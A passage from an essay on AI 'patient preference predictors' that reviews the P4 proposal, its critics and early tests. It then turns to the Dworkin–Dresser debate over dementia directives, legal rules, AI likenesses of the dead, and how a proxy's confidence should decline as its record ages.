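In most of the studies that Auriemma and colleagues reviewed, more than 70% of preferences were stable. A patient's earlier answer may therefore be a slightly better guide than a relative's guess, but the studies involved different people and questions. However, a relative, unlike a document, can notice that the patient has changed.

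### A predictor trained on the patient's own words

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use public surveys to predict a patient's treatment wishes from facts such as age and sex. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a typical member of a group. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded with the P4, a version that uses a language model trained further on material from or about the patient.

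The material could include emails, blog posts, medical records, answers to questionnaires and choices between hypothetical treatments. Relatives could add what they know. The paper's example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want artificial feeding to continue. A P4 would predict which treatment S would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how sure she would be. Her relatives and doctors would treat the prediction as one source of evidence.

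The 2024 proposal barely addresses old data. It recommends that developers honour a patient's request to leave some out, such as social media posts from more than a decade ago that no longer reflect their values, but this protects only people who thought to ask. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a reply to critics, argues that a P4 could be more current than the alternatives because it could include data from the patient's last weeks or months, whereas a directive may be many years old and relatives may have been out of touch.

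A model trained on recent data may still give that data too little weight. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, points out that this kind of training discards the date of a statement, who heard it and whether it was a joke. In the paper's example, an unconscious woman spent most of her life in a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people. Shortly before her accident, she told a close friend that she had begun to doubt this, but she kept repeating the church's view to her family. A P4 would probably report the old view, because it appears far more often in her messages.

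Giving recent statements more weight, as time-weighted training does, wouldn't help here because she was expressing both views at the same time. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would find the patient's relevant statements and show them word for word, with dates and sources. The family could then see that she said one thing to her parents and another to her friend. The tool would expose private messages and leave the family to resolve the conflict. Even so, it seems safer than a P4 when the patient can no longer correct a wrong inference, because other people can at least check the evidence.

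Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, worry that a P4 might fall back on the most common opinion in its general training data while using the patient's favourite phrases, which would make a generic answer sound personal. They add that in end-of-life decisions nobody can check afterwards whether the prediction was right.

Earp and colleagues accept that a model's predictions can't be certain, but note that the same is true of relatives' predictions. They suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would make predictions from older data and compare them with what these people say shortly before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards. This would be a good test of whether a model has become outdated, although the illness itself might change a person's values.

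### What researchers have tested

Earp and colleagues say in the 2026 paper that they haven't yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype. The closest experiments used simulated patients or people who could still speak for themselves.

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The best of their three models was right 70.6% of the time, and all three predicted this more accurately than the participants' partners did. These were statistical models fitted to the survey data, not language models trained on a person's writing.

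Sim and colleagues had 15 people aged 40 or over train a GPT-4o agent and then compare its decisions with their own in five scenarios about resuscitation. The decisions matched 86.7% of the time. The scenarios ranged from a treatable infection to having only weeks to live, so an agent that gave the most common answers might also have scored well. The participants had only just trained the agent, so the result doesn't show how it would perform with ten-year-old data. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients, based on choices made by people who had had cancer.

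*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises a problem that none of these experiments addresses. A model built while someone is well may correctly predict what they think about a future illness, but not what they will want once they have it.

### Margo's earlier instructions

People with dementia may be unable to weigh a medical decision but still have clear likes and dislikes, which can conflict with what they once asked for. The best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described in 1991. She painted the same picture over and over, lost her place in the mysteries she read, and seemed one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines that Margo, while competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. If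 she then caught life-threatening pneumonia, the document would rule out the antibiotics that would cure it.

Dworkin thinks respect for Margo's autonomy requires following the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's whole life good. Margo still has experiential interests, but Dworkin believes she can no longer form opinions about her critical interests, so her earlier opinions stand. He calls her right to have them respected *precedent autonomy*. This right doesn't depend on whether she correctly predicted what dementia would be like, because he thinks the point of autonomy is to let people shape their own lives, even if they do it badly. He allows that people might have other reasons for refusing to let a contented woman die.

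The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that the Margo who exists now should come first and should be given the antibiotics. Healthy people often write directives knowing little about the illness, and by the time Margo could discover that she was wrong about dementia, she could no longer revise her directive. Many people also care less about the overall shape of their lives than Dworkin supposes.

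In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people in the earlier stages of Alzheimer's can still value things. They can do this without a view of their whole lives, as long as they think it would be a mistake to stop caring about something, or feel proud or ashamed of how well they live up to it. On her view, carers should then act on those present values and help with the planning they can no longer manage. Her argument gives no reason to reject Dworkin's answer for patients who have only passing desires left.

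Suppose Ruth is 80, has dementia, and lives in a care home. In 2026 she wrote that she would find group activities there humiliating, but now she joins the singing every afternoon. If avoiding humiliation was central to the life she wanted, a proxy following Dworkin would ask the staff to find her something else to do. A proxy following Dresser would let her sing. A proxy following Jaworska would first ask what the singing means to her. If she is proud of knowing the words and likes helping the others, she values it, and the proxy should support her.

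The evidence on treatment wishes somewhat supports Dresser's worry that directives are poorly informed. It doesn't refute Dworkin, because his argument doesn't depend on people making good predictions. But the precedent autonomy he defends protects decisions that Margo herself made. If she had signed nothing, and a model had inferred from her emails that she would refuse antibiotics, there would be no earlier decision to respect. So even on Dworkin's view, an inferred value is a weak reason to override what a contented person now seems to want.

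The law doesn't fully adopt any of these positions. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires people who decide for someone else to consider that person's past and present wishes and feelings. A valid advance refusal of treatment is binding, but it lapses if the person has done something "clearly inconsistent" with it. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a doctor may carry out euthanasia based on a patient's earlier written request when advanced dementia prevents the patient from confirming it.

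### After death

An agent's authority under a power of attorney ends when the principal dies, and a proxy's should too. If Ruth dies, the supplier should immediately cancel the proxy's access to the cooperative's voting system. Her family might still want to keep the model to ask it questions or hear her stories.

Once Ruth can no longer revise the model, it should be frozen and labeled with the date of her last contribution. If the supplier let it keep "developing", any new opinions would come from the language model or the people talking to it, since Ruth could no longer supply evidence. In an Arizona court in 2025, an AI likeness of Chris Pelkey, who died in a road-rage shooting in 2021, spoke to his killer about forgiveness. His sister had written the words. They may have been true to him, but they were her account of what he would have said.

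The instructions Ruth leaves for her archive should also cover whether the model may be kept after her death, and for how long. British data-protection law covers only living people, so she can't rely on it to have the model deleted then. If she leaves no instructions, the supplier should retire the model, and her executor should be able to require this. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska argue in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024) that anyone who would talk to such a system should have to consent too. Ruth's permission wouldn't oblige her daughter to receive messages from it.

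### Acting on an ageing record

While Ruth is alive but unable to revise her model, a person she has appointed should make the decisions she can't, with the proxy as an adviser. Capacity depends on the decision, so she may be able to choose where to sit or whom to see long after she can no longer judge the risks of an operation, and the proxy should leave those choices to her. Her appointee also needs the power to switch the proxy off, since she can't do it herself.

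The proxy should still record the date of its evidence and cover only subjects she discussed. It shouldn't use her views on rents to give advice about surgery, and a decision that can't be undone should rest on something she said explicitly.

The proxy should also become less confident as the record ages. Suppose it is 90% sure of Ruth's view on a yes-or-no question when she last answers, and each year there is a 2% chance that she switches sides. After t years:

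chance that she still holds the recorded view = 0.5 + (0.9 − 0.5) × (1 − 2 × 0.02)ᵗ

The record's reliability falls to 83% after five years, 77% after ten and 68% after twenty, when it would about match the average surrogate's. The 2% is only an illustration, and a serious illness could raise it. The right value of t depends on how the dispute over Margo is resolved. It stops growing when Ruth loses capacity if the aim is to follow the last values she held while competent, but keeps growing if the aim is to follow what she wants now.

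Her present reactions should count even if she can't explain them. If she pulls away from a feeding tube once, she may be in pain or confused by an infection, so the staff should look for a treatable cause. If she does it on different days and with different carers, her appointee and doctors should treat it as evidence of what she wants, even if it conflicts with the record. For small, easily reversed matters such as the singing, her enjoyment is a sufficient reason.
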